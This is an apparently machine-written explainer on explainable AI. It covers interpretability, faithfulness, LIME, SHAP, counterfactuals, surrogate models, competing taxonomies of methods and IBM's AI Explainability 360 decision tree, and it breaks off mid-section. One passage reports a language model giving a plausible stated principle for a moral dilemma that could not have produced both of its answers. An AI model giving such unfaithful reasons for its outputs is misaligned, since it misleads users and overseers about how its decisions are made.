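# Explainable AI: how explanation methods are classified, and whether requiring explanations makes deployed models transparent

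## The basic terms: explanation, interpretability and transparency

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that develops methods for telling people why a machine-learning model gave the output it gave. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from patterns in data, and those patterns can be so many and so entangled that nobody can follow them, including the people who built the model. Such a model is usually called a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) notes that the term covers both models too complicated for any human to comprehend and models whose owners keep them secret.

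Suppose a bank refuses a loan applicant because of a model's score. At least four people may have questions. The applicant wants to know why, whether the refusal rests on a mistake, and what to change before applying again. The bank bought the model from a software company, and its lending manager wants to know whether to rely on it for customers like this one. The developer at the software company wants to find faults, since the model may have learned an accidental pattern in the training data that has nothing to do with repaying loans. The regulator wants to know whether the model treats people of different races or sexes differently across thousands of decisions. In policy terms, the software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the applicant is the affected person. An explanation duty is a legal or contractual obligation to answer any of these questions.

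*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes cases by who lacks the reason for a decision. In the first case, only the affected person lacks it, because the bank that made the decision could find out the reason but does not share it. In other cases the experts do not know the reason either, and in some they could not possibly find it. A law can solve the first problem by requiring the bank to disclose the reason, but where the experts don't know it, the requirement achieves nothing until somebody has a method for finding it.

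### Inspecting, understanding and being persuaded

In this field, an explanation is a human-readable account of a model or one of its outputs, and an explanation method is a procedure that produces one. Developers can either build an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it computes its output, or train any model and use a separate method to produce an account afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. Rudin's example of an interpretable model is a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes. It predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that takes more than 130 inputs.

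Nobody has settled how simple a model must be to count as interpretable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposed a strict standard, under which a person should be able to take the input and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. By that standard, a very long rule list or a very deep decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A looser standard requires only that each part of the model mean something on its own, but a part's meaning can depend on the rest of the model. Lipton notes that in a simple weighted sum that predicts flu, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age or immune status. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

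Publishing a model does not make it interpretable. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. Even this network has 941 weights, the numbers that control its behaviour. A person could read all of them and learn almost nothing about why one student's prediction is low. Other kinds of model can have the same problem. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Why Should I Trust You?* that if thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights by finding the internal parts and steps that produce it.

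An explanation can be easy to follow and still be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model actually does. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes that the reason is the one the model used. For that judge, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, worse than having no explanation.

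Language models can give plausible reasons for their answers that don't reflect how they produced them. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve and kill the men. The stated principle sounds plausible, but it cannot have produced both answers. People are not good at noticing such problems unaided. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was incorrect.

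Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people whether an explanation looks right, since anyone able to judge that would already understand the model. They also expect no explanation short of the model itself to be perfectly faithful, so they want to assess whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. Researchers still disagree about what to measure. One account in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) requires the model's internal computation to run through whatever the explanation names, while a rival account requires only that the model's score drop when that thing is removed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available proxies rest on different assumptions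 and their results vary across tasks and models.

### How five common explanations are made

Researchers disagree about how to classify explanation methods, but a few terms are needed to describe them. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as a particular refusal, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of model. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output.

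LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is local and model-agnostic. It fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one input, as follows:

1. Rewrite the input as parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a picture.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the complex model on every copy and record its output.
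4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that near copies count for more.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the recorded outputs, using only a small number of parts. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises $L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$, where $L$ is the mismatch between $g$ and the complex model $f$, $\pi_x$ is the closeness weighting around the input $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on unseen messages. For one message, LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism group. The classifier had learned to rely on formatting, which the accuracy figure did not reveal.

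SHAP is a feature attribution that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took from game theory, where the same formula shares out a team's winnings among its players. It starts from a base value, the model's average output when nothing is known about the applicant. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and notes how far each one moves the average. Since the order of revealing can change the result, SHAP averages over all possible orders. For feature $i$ the contribution is

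$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The quantity $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values. The bracket is the change in this average when feature $i$ is added to $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

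An invented loan model scores applicants out of 100 using two features, income and debt. The average score is 60. It falls to 50 when only the applicant's income is known and to 55 when only the debt is known. When both are known, the score is 30. If income comes first, it accounts for −10 and debt for the remaining −20. If debt comes first, it accounts for −5 and income for −25. Averaging the two orders gives −17.5 for income and −12.5 for debt, which add to the average score to give the model's output: 60 − 17.5 − 12.5 = 30. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive attribution that sums to the output and also has two further properties. The more important of these is that a feature's number must not fall when the model changes to depend on it more.

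Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so computing $v(S)$ requires substitutes for the unknown values. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over people who share the applicant's known values. Another version, which *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) calls widely used, draws the unknown values from everybody. When features are correlated, as income and debt may well be, the two versions give different numbers for the same refusal. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features form about a million groups, so software usually estimates the sum from samples.

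A gradient explanation measures how fast a model's output would change if each input changed by a tiny amount while the others stayed fixed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed this for image classifiers. They took the derivative of the score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel, which needs one backward pass through the network. They then displayed the sizes of the derivatives as a picture called a saliency map, where the brightest pixels are those where a tiny change would move the score most. A gradient differs from a SHAP value. If the loan model cuts the score of everyone earning under £40,000 by the same amount, an applicant earning £30,000 can have a large negative SHAP value for income but a gradient of zero, because a slightly higher income would not change the score. Rudin's paper criticises saliency maps using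 two made from the same photograph. One shows the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute, yet they look essentially the same.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the decision would have been different. Wachter and colleagues give the case of an applicant who earned £30,000, was refused, and would have got the loan on £45,000. To find such a case, the computer holds the model fixed and searches for a new input $x'$ that minimises

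$$\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is the distance from the real input $x$. The search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. Starting again from different random points can turn up several counterfactuals, and the applicant may find one of them easier to act on than another.

The result of the search depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results, which tends to leave most features unchanged. When they used ordinary squared distance on their law school network, the search returned a student whose race was 0.3, though only 0 and 1 were meaningful values. With race restricted to those two values, it returned a student with a grade average of −1.6.

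A surrogate model is a simpler model trained to imitate a complex one and interpreted in its place. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) use a decision tree as the surrogate. Their procedure estimates what typical inputs look like, generates new ones, and labels them with the complex model. It picks the yes-or-no question that best separates the labels, then repeats the process in each branch with new inputs that belong there. It does not use the true outcomes, because the aim is to copy the model, including its mistakes. Success is measured by fidelity, which is how often the tree and the complex model agree on inputs that were not used to train either.

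An explanation with high fidelity can still be seriously wrong. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of interpreting random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees, and they warn that a method can reproduce a forest's predictions closely while relying on different variables. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but doesn't use race. Because both variables correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could match the model's predictions fairly well with a rule about race, and a defendant would be told that the prediction was due to being black. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may depend on race, but the fitted model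 could not establish whether it does.

### From expert systems to the 2010s

Systems were easier to explain when people wrote their rules. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could show the rule behind a diagnosis: if the organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. Neural networks contain no such rules, so in the 1990s researchers began trying to extract rules from them. Trepan, an early method described in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), queried a trained network and built a decision tree from its outputs, much as Bastani and colleagues did later. Müller dates the first work called explainable AI to the 2000s and early 2010s. The field revived during the 2010s, as deep neural networks came to dominate image recognition and scores like COMPAS drew public criticism. Saliency maps appeared in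 2013, LIME in 2016, and both SHAP and Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals in 2017. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, led to a long argument about whether it contains a right to explanation.

### A test of transparency

"Transparency" has the loosest meaning of the three terms. Lipton uses it to mean understanding how a model works. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. A definition based on use is more practical for judging whether explanations work. By this definition, an explanation makes a system transparent if its recipient can predict the system's behaviour, find its errors or contest its decision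 better than with the output alone.

The comparison with the output alone matters because the output already provides some information about the model. An applicant who knows only about the refusal can guess that a slightly poorer applicant would also be refused. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, an observer sees a model's answer and predicts its answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it, and only the improvement counts. Günther and colleagues start their proofs from a similar minimum requirement. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model can behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already implied. Contesting a decision requires more than prediction does. Lipton argues that the explanation has to consist of claims that could turn out false, and that the person needs some way to get the decision changed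 if the claims are false.

The same explanation can be adequate for one recipient but not for another. An applicant told "You would have got the loan on £45,000" can predict the result of a future application, and has grounds to complain if the bank recorded the wrong salary. The statement is of very little use to the regulator. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision.

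An explanation can also pass one part of the test and fail another. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. The tool would score very well in an experiment that counted only the errors people caught, but its users still could not predict how the model would treat the next case.

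## How explanation methods are classified and where the classifications conflict

A developer who wants to give a loan applicant or a regulator a usable explanation first has to choose a method, and researchers publish several hundred papers on explainable AI every year. Some of those papers offer classifications, usually called taxonomies, to guide readers. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that propose or discuss one. The selection was not systematic, but Speith considers it representative. The classifications in these papers share three distinctions but have little else in common.

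### The three shared distinctions

The broadest distinction is between interpretable models, where the explanation is built in, and post-hoc methods. Authors also call interpretable models ante-hoc, intrinsic or transparent. The usual examples are linear regression, decision trees, rule lists and nearest-neighbour models, which predict a new case from the most similar old ones. These models count as interpretable only when they are small.

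Explanations can also be local or global. Speith points out that this distinction applies to interpretable models too, since a person can trace one applicant's path through a decision tree that is too large to understand as a whole. Some authors add a level in between for explanations of a group of cases.

The third distinction is between model-agnostic methods and model-specific ones, which work only on certain kinds of model. SHAP exists in both forms. The general version treats the model as a black box, but Zhong notes in *GFGE* (2026) that a variant called TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees.

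Under these labels, LIME is post-hoc, local and model-agnostic. A saliency map is also post-hoc and local, but it is model-specific because it needs the network's derivatives. A surrogate tree is post-hoc, global and model-agnostic. These labels are still commonly used. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), for example, sorts methods by the same three properties and adds only the type of explanation, such as rules or counterfactuals.

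### Four ways of building a classification

Beyond the shared distinctions, Speith found four approaches to classification. One classifies methods by functioning, meaning how a method gets information out of the model. Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller (2019) separate methods that perturb the input slightly and measure how the output changes from methods that exploit the model's structure, such as its gradients. They have a further category for meta-explanations, which combine and compare other methods' explanations. Speith recommends this approach to people developing new methods, because it shows them which mechanisms already exist.

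Somebody choosing a method for a product usually knows what kind of explanation the product's users need, so a classification by result is more useful. Its categories are feature importance, surrogate models and examples, such as training cases about which the model is unusually certain. McDermid and colleagues (2021) mostly follow this classification, with categories for feature importance and examples but none for surrogate models. Speith thinks that most people can quickly understand feature importances and examples, but that surrogate models are for readers with a solid background in machine learning.

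The conceptual approach describes each method along several dimensions, starting with the three shared distinctions. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) concentrates on one more dimension, which is whether the explanation consists of numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture. Speith considers the conceptual approach best for researchers, including those from other disciplines, who want an overview of the whole field, because anyone can add the dimension they care about. But there is no obvious limit to how many dimensions can be added, and Sokol and Flach proposed more than 30, which is too many for an overview.

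Speith calls the last approach mixed. Arrieta and colleagues (2020), Angelov and colleagues (2021) and Belle and Papantonis (2021) all draw a tree that first separates built-in from post-hoc methods and then model-agnostic from model-specific ones. At the bottom, they put explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation side by side. Speith recommends these papers to newcomers because they cover so many methods, yet also calls the layout highly misleading. The four categories overlap because "visual" describes what a result looks like and "local" describes how much of the model it covers. LIME, for example, fits all four, though they appear in the tree as alternatives.

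### One method under several headings

Speith also checked how these papers classify well-known methods. Two of these methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, are feature attribution methods for neural networks that compare the real input with a neutral one, such as a black image. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from the neutral input to the real one, then multiplies that average by the feature's total change. DeepLIFT compares each unit's responses to the two inputs and passes the differences back, layer by layer, to the input features.

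| Method | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo (format) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Simplification | Feature importance, by perturbation | Surrogates | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by gradients | Local perturbations | Visual |
| DeepLIFT | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by perturbation | Use of model structure | Visual |
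| Counterfactuals | Local explanation | Examples | Not listed | Not listed |

Classifications of LIME differ mostly in terminology. "Simplification" and "surrogates" are two names for the same category, and users read the feature importances off LIME's surrogate model.

McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based, while Samek and Müller do the reverse. Both classifications are supposed to describe how the methods work, so they contradict each other. This is probably because each method fits both labels, and an author whose scheme allows only one has to choose. Each method compares the real input with an altered one and uses the inside of the network to do so.

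Researchers classify counterfactuals in different ways. Belle and Papantonis list them as local explanations but discuss them under simplification, McDermid and colleagues treat them as examples, and Speith proposes putting them under feature relevance. Each label has some justification. The counterfactual "you would have got the loan on £45,000" concerns one applicant, describes an example of a successful applicant, and shows that income mattered. SHAP is classified much more consistently. Angelov and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, and McDermid and colleagues all put it under feature importance or a near synonym.

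### Søgaard's objection to "post-hoc"

In *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2022) examined ten classifications and found each redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Molnar's is redundant because it treats model-agnostic and post-hoc as separate properties, although every model-agnostic method has to be post-hoc. Atanasova and colleagues sort methods into those that use gradients, perturbations or simplification. This leaves no place for methods that read a network's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each word in a text influences the processing of the others. Kotonya and Toni have separate categories for explanations based on attention and explanations in the form of rules, so a method that derives rules from attention weights belongs in both.

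Six methods appeared in more than one of the classifications, and four of them were labelled inconsistently. This is a small sample, but the labels were local, global, built-in and post-hoc, the terms on which Speith found the most agreement. Most authors call LIME local, for example, while Das and colleagues call it both local and global. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, had discussed running it on many inputs and combining the results to explain the whole model. Authors evidently agree that the local–global distinction matters, but not on whether it applies to the method or to how someone uses it.

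Søgaard's main complaint is that "post-hoc" has two meanings in classifications that also divide methods into local and global. For a local method, it means after inference, because the method explains an output the model has already produced for one input. For a global method, it means after training, because a separate round of training produces the explanation once the model is finished.

A stricter definition can answer this part of the objection. If "post-hoc" always means that a separate method produces the explanation after the model is trained, both LIME and a surrogate tree qualify. But some cases are still borderline. A probing classifier is a small model that researchers train to detect some property in a network's internal activity, such as whether a noun is plural. If they train it together with the network during the last pass through the data, it is neither clearly built in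 nor clearly post-hoc.

Søgaard's replacement drops the distinction and classifies methods along two dimensions. A method is global if it fits its own parameters to a sample of data, and local otherwise. It is backward if it sends gradients or similar signals back through the network, and forward otherwise. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are both local and backward, whereas the papers that Speith compared had put them in different categories and disagreed about which belonged in which. Reading attention weights is local and forward, and a probing classifier is global and forward. Global backward methods use training signals to change or extend the network's weights.

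Such definitions are useful because they support conclusions about whole classes of methods. Søgaard argues that no method in one of the four classes can be equivalent to a method in another, so researchers don't need to look for equivalences between classes. Søgaard also argues, less convincingly, that only global methods can be unfaithful, since local ones just read off quantities and aren't meant to imitate anything. But Søgaard counts LIME as local, and LIME imitates the model near one input, sometimes badly. Taken literally, the definition would make LIME global, because LIME fits the weights of a surrogate to a sample of altered inputs.

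### Attempts at a common scheme

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tried to resolve the differences by merging existing work. They selected more than 50 surveys, identified the terms that meant the same thing, and arranged the rest in the order in which somebody would build an explanation system:

- The problem definition covers the task, the type of data and how interpretable the model already is.
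- The "explanator" is the component that produces explanations. Its properties include the access it needs, what it explains, how it presents the result, and whether users can interact with it.
- The metrics measure the quality of explanations. Some need no human judgement, some need people's opinions, and some need a test of people and system working together on the real task.

Schwalbe and Finzel's merged taxonomy has room for methods and models that the usual pairs exclude. They place hybrids between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. One is DeepRED, which extracts rules from the outputs of a network's layers without depending on the full architecture. They also place partly interpretable models, and models that produce an explanation alongside each prediction, between interpretable models and post-hoc methods. LIME is still hard to classify, and they call it a "corner case" because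 it both scores features and approximates the boundary between decisions.

Speith's solution keeps the conceptual dimensions, adds functioning and result as two more, and lets a method have several entries under each. LIME can then be listed as producing both a surrogate model and feature relevances. Counterfactuals fit less well. Speith puts them in the same category as TCAV, which measures how much a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, matters to a class, such as zebras. A counterfactual changes values already in the input, whereas TCAV uses concepts the user has defined, and Speith concedes that the category may need subdivisions. Speith also suggests a searchable database of methods and, following IBM's decision tree for developers, a series of questions that leads to a suitable method.

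Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, object that the earlier classifications rest on subjective preferences. They want to replace these with definitions from category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes processes by their types of input and output and by how they combine. In their notation, a system that explains itself is a process

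$$\eta: X\times P\to Y\times E$$

which takes data $X$ and parameters $P$ and returns predictions $Y$ and explanations $E$. The familiar distinctions become differences in what the explaining process receives. A model-agnostic explainer receives the original model's outputs and inputs, $Y\times X$. A model-specific explainer also receives the model's parameters, so its input is $Y\times X\times P$.

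These definitions are precise, but they leave some conflicts. A post-hoc explainer has the same input, $Y\times X\times P$, as a model-specific one. Barbiero and colleagues list LIME as both post-hoc and model-agnostic, which is consistent only if LIME doesn't use part of its input. They define an explanation as a set of sentences in a formal language, or as an interpretation of such sentences, but the definition doesn't require the sentences to be true of the model.

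The formal approach shows that explanations in different formats can contain the same information. A saliency map and a LIME bar chart that cover the same pixels both give each pixel a degree of relevance, so either can be converted into the other. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that experiments comparing the two displays test the visualisation, not the expressive power of the explanation. The format can still matter a great deal to the person reading the explanation. Speith notes that text takes time to read and so may be unsuitable where people have to decide quickly.

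A more modest option is to classify fewer methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) covers only methods that explain a single output as a sum of feature contributions, and compares them by which mathematical axioms they satisfy. Authors can then check a method against the axioms rather than relying only on intuition about what it resembles, but this doesn't help readers choose between an attribution and a counterfactual.

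### Classifications by audience and purpose

Another tradition starts from the people who need an explanation rather than from the method. In 2021 NIST published four principles of explainable AI. A system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs, its intended recipients should be able to understand them, and the explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should also respect its knowledge limits by operating only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output. These principles are requirements and don't sort methods into groups. A LIME explanation, for example, might satisfy the principle about understanding but violate the one about accuracy.

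The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute, a national centre for AI research, published guidance in 2020 that distinguishes explanations by what they tell the affected person:

- A rationale explanation gives the reasons for the decision in plain language.
- A responsibility explanation names who developed and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
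- A data explanation covers which data went into the decision and how the organisation used them.
- A fairness explanation describes the steps taken against bias.
- A safety and performance explanation does the same for accuracy, reliability and security.
- An impact explanation describes how the organisation considered and monitors the system's effects on people.

Methods such as SHAP and LIME mainly help with the first of these. A bank, for example, can tell a refused applicant whom to contact without using any explanation method. A developer would therefore learn little from the technical schemes about most of what the ICO and the Turing Institute want people to be told.

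Explanations of a decision's rationale can also serve different purposes. *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements* (2021) distinguishes two claims about a loan. LIME and SHAP provide evidence that an applicant without enough income won't get the loan, while counterfactual methods provide evidence that she would get it if she increased her income. An applicant planning to reapply needs the second claim, whatever category the method belongs to.

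Pluralists defend having many classifications. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) attributes the lack of agreed definitions to several communities having different but compatible concerns. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) treats explanation methods as instruments whose suitability can't be judged without knowing what they should explain and to whom. Speith takes a similar view. Conflicting taxonomies are acceptable as practical tools with different uses, though they would be failures if they claimed to describe what kinds of method exist.

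Pluralism resolves some of the conflicts, since a method developer can reasonably file LIME under perturbation while a product designer files it under feature importance. It does not resolve the conflict over DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, where two groups of authors classified by the same property and contradicted each other. Audiences are also harder to separate than the pluralist reply suggests. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports an interview study by Hoffman and colleagues in which people adopted the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that were not their own. The interviewees also wanted global explanations that referred to particular cases, but a strict local–global division would separate the two.

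### Where language models fit

Most of the classifications that Speith and Søgaard reviewed were designed for models with a fixed set of outputs, such as "refuse" or "approve". Recent schemes for language models often sort methods by how far they look inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has four categories: behavioural methods, which relate inputs to outputs; attributional methods, which measure the influence of input features; concept-based methods, which search the hidden layers for ideas that people recognise; and mechanistic interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use nearly the same list but give probing its own section, whereas *Agentic Large Language Models* treats probes as the tools of the concept-based approach.

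The old disagreements persist. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) includes feature attribution among the behavioural methods, while the two 2026 schemes separate the two. The 2025 paper also notes that people often call behavioural methods "post-hoc". This usage gives the word a third meaning, because most mechanistic research also examines models after training. Barez and colleagues group probing with "related post-hoc analyses".

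Mechanistic interpretability is hard to classify by the three shared distinctions. It is model-specific, since it needs access to a network's internals, but it can be either post-hoc or built in. Barez and colleagues cover both methods that analyse finished networks and ways of training networks with fewer active connections so that they are easier to interpret. Its scope is also unclear. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with local explanations and describes its aim as explaining how a language model works as a whole, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the existing results as partial explanations of processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

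Authors disagree on whether mechanistic interpretability belongs to explainable AI. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) lists it as one branch of methods for explaining language models that generate text word by word. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) contrasts it with explainable AI, whose methods it describes as piecemeal and useful only in specific contexts. *Understanding Large Language Models* instead sorts the research by the three levels that David Marr proposed for studying the brain: what problem a system solves, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure.

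Zhong instead labels each step of a method rather than the method as a whole. A step can interpret the data, read the model's structure, record its outputs, run an additional analysis, or select and present the findings. For example, one method for finding counterfactuals in a random forest reads the leaves of the trees, searches the regions they define, and checks the forest's prediction for each candidate. Under the usual scheme, this method would need several labels. Zhong assigned all the labels alone, so nobody yet knows whether independent readers would assign the same ones. The framework also requires every claim in an explanation to have a recorded source. If a language model writes a reason for its answer and nobody can trace the source of that reason, Zhong records the explanation as unresolved and gives it no category.

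## What a classification for developers can and cannot guarantee

A developer needs a classification that leads from someone's question to a piece of software. IBM tried to provide one in 2019 with AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit with eight explanation methods, two quality metrics and a decision tree for choosing among the methods. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argue in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* that earlier classifications helped people understand the literature but did not guide practitioners to a method.

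### IBM's decision tree

A user of the tree first decides whether one fixed explanation is enough or whether the person receiving it wants to ask follow-up questions. The next choices are whether to explain the data or the model, and whether to explain one output or the whole model. The user then chooses between an interpretable model, a model that produces its own explanations, and a post-hoc method. The last choice is the form of the explanation. Post-hoc methods can explain one output through features or similar cases, and a whole model through a surrogate or a visualisation. Three endpoints contain only a question mark because the toolkit had no method for them, and one of these is the entire interactive branch.

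Arya and colleagues follow three people at a bank through the tree, though they expect that a data scientist will usually make the choices on other people's behalf:

- A loan officer wants to check the model's recommendation to approve an applicant called Alice. The path is fixed, model, one output, post-hoc, similar cases, and it ends at ProtoDash, which picks out a few representative past applicants who resemble Alice. If earlier officers wrote down their reasons, the officer can instead use TED, which learns to predict a reason along with each decision.
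- Bob, a refused applicant, wants to know why and what he could change. His path differs only in the last step, where he chooses features, and it ends at the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM). CEM finds the least that would have been enough for the same decision, and the smallest additions that would have changed it.
- A bank executive wants to know whether the model's reasoning is sound in general. The path is fixed, model, whole model, post-hoc, surrogate, and it ends at ProfWeight. This method uses a trained neural network to decide how much each training case should count, then retrains a simple model on the reweighted cases. The executive could also use BRCG, which learns a short set of rules, and train it on the complex model's predictions.

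By the end of a path through the tree, the developer knows what the method explains and what form the explanation will take. None of the tree's questions cover the access a method needs, although the toolkit's code separates methods that need only a model's predictions from those that need its internals. CEM needs the internals, so a bank that bought its model from a software company and can only send it queries may be unable to run the method the tree recommends for Bob.

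### What the tree leaves open

Even a correctly chosen method may not answer the question that led to it. For ProtoDash, the toolkit also calculates how important each feature is to the match between Alice and a past applicant:

$$\theta_j=\exp\left(-\frac{|x_j-x'_j|}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is Alice's value for feature $j$, $x'_j$ is the past applicant's value, and $\sigma_j$ is how much the feature typically varies. The formula does not use the model, so if both applicants have three credit cards, that feature gets the highest possible importance even if the model ignores credit cards. The loan officer learns that Alice resembles somebody the bank approved, which is some reassurance, but does not learn what the recommendation depended on.

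The executive has a similar problem. ProfWeight is meant to make the simple model perform better, not agree with the network. The simple model can become more accurate while relying on different features than the network the bank uses.

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all belong on Bob's branch, although the lists of influential features that LIME and SHAP produce don't tell him what to change. This wasn't a problem in 2019, because the toolkit contained neither of them and the branch could only lead to a contrastive method. IBM later added both, and by 2021 the same sequence of answers led to methods for two different questions, with no further step in the tree to separate them.

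*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a financial institution that wanted answers to four questions about each of its models. It used LIME and SHAP to answer "What features drove a decision for a certain input?" and CEM to answer a separate question, which features could change minimally to alter the decision. The other two questions were which features matter most in general and whether similar inputs get the same decision. This list of questions is more useful than the branch labels, but it is weak evidence that the toolkit covers what institutions need, because the toolkit had inspired some of the questions.

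Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that people cannot be expected to translate their questions into a choice of method. Bob thinks "why me?" rather than in terms such as "local", "post-hoc" and "features". Two people may also ask the same question about the same output for different reasons, and so need different methods. Vlases and Morrison propose that a language model should take the question in ordinary words and select a suitable method. They have not yet tested whether this works better than letting people choose. Even if the model always selected a suitable method, the resulting explanation could still be wrong.

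The toolkit's two metrics are meant to help with that problem. One, called Faithfulness, checks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are the ones that matter most to the model. It replaces one feature at a time with a "no information" value, records the model's probability for the original decision, and restores the feature before moving to the next. The score is

$$\phi=-\rho(\theta,p)$$

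where $\theta$ lists the importances in the explanation, $p$ lists the recorded probabilities, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Suppose an explanation gives debt an importance of 0.6, income 0.3 and age 0.1, and removing them one at a time leaves the probability of refusal at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The score is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. The other metric, Monotonicity, starts with every feature blank and restores those that favour the decision, from least to most important. The probability should rise at each step.

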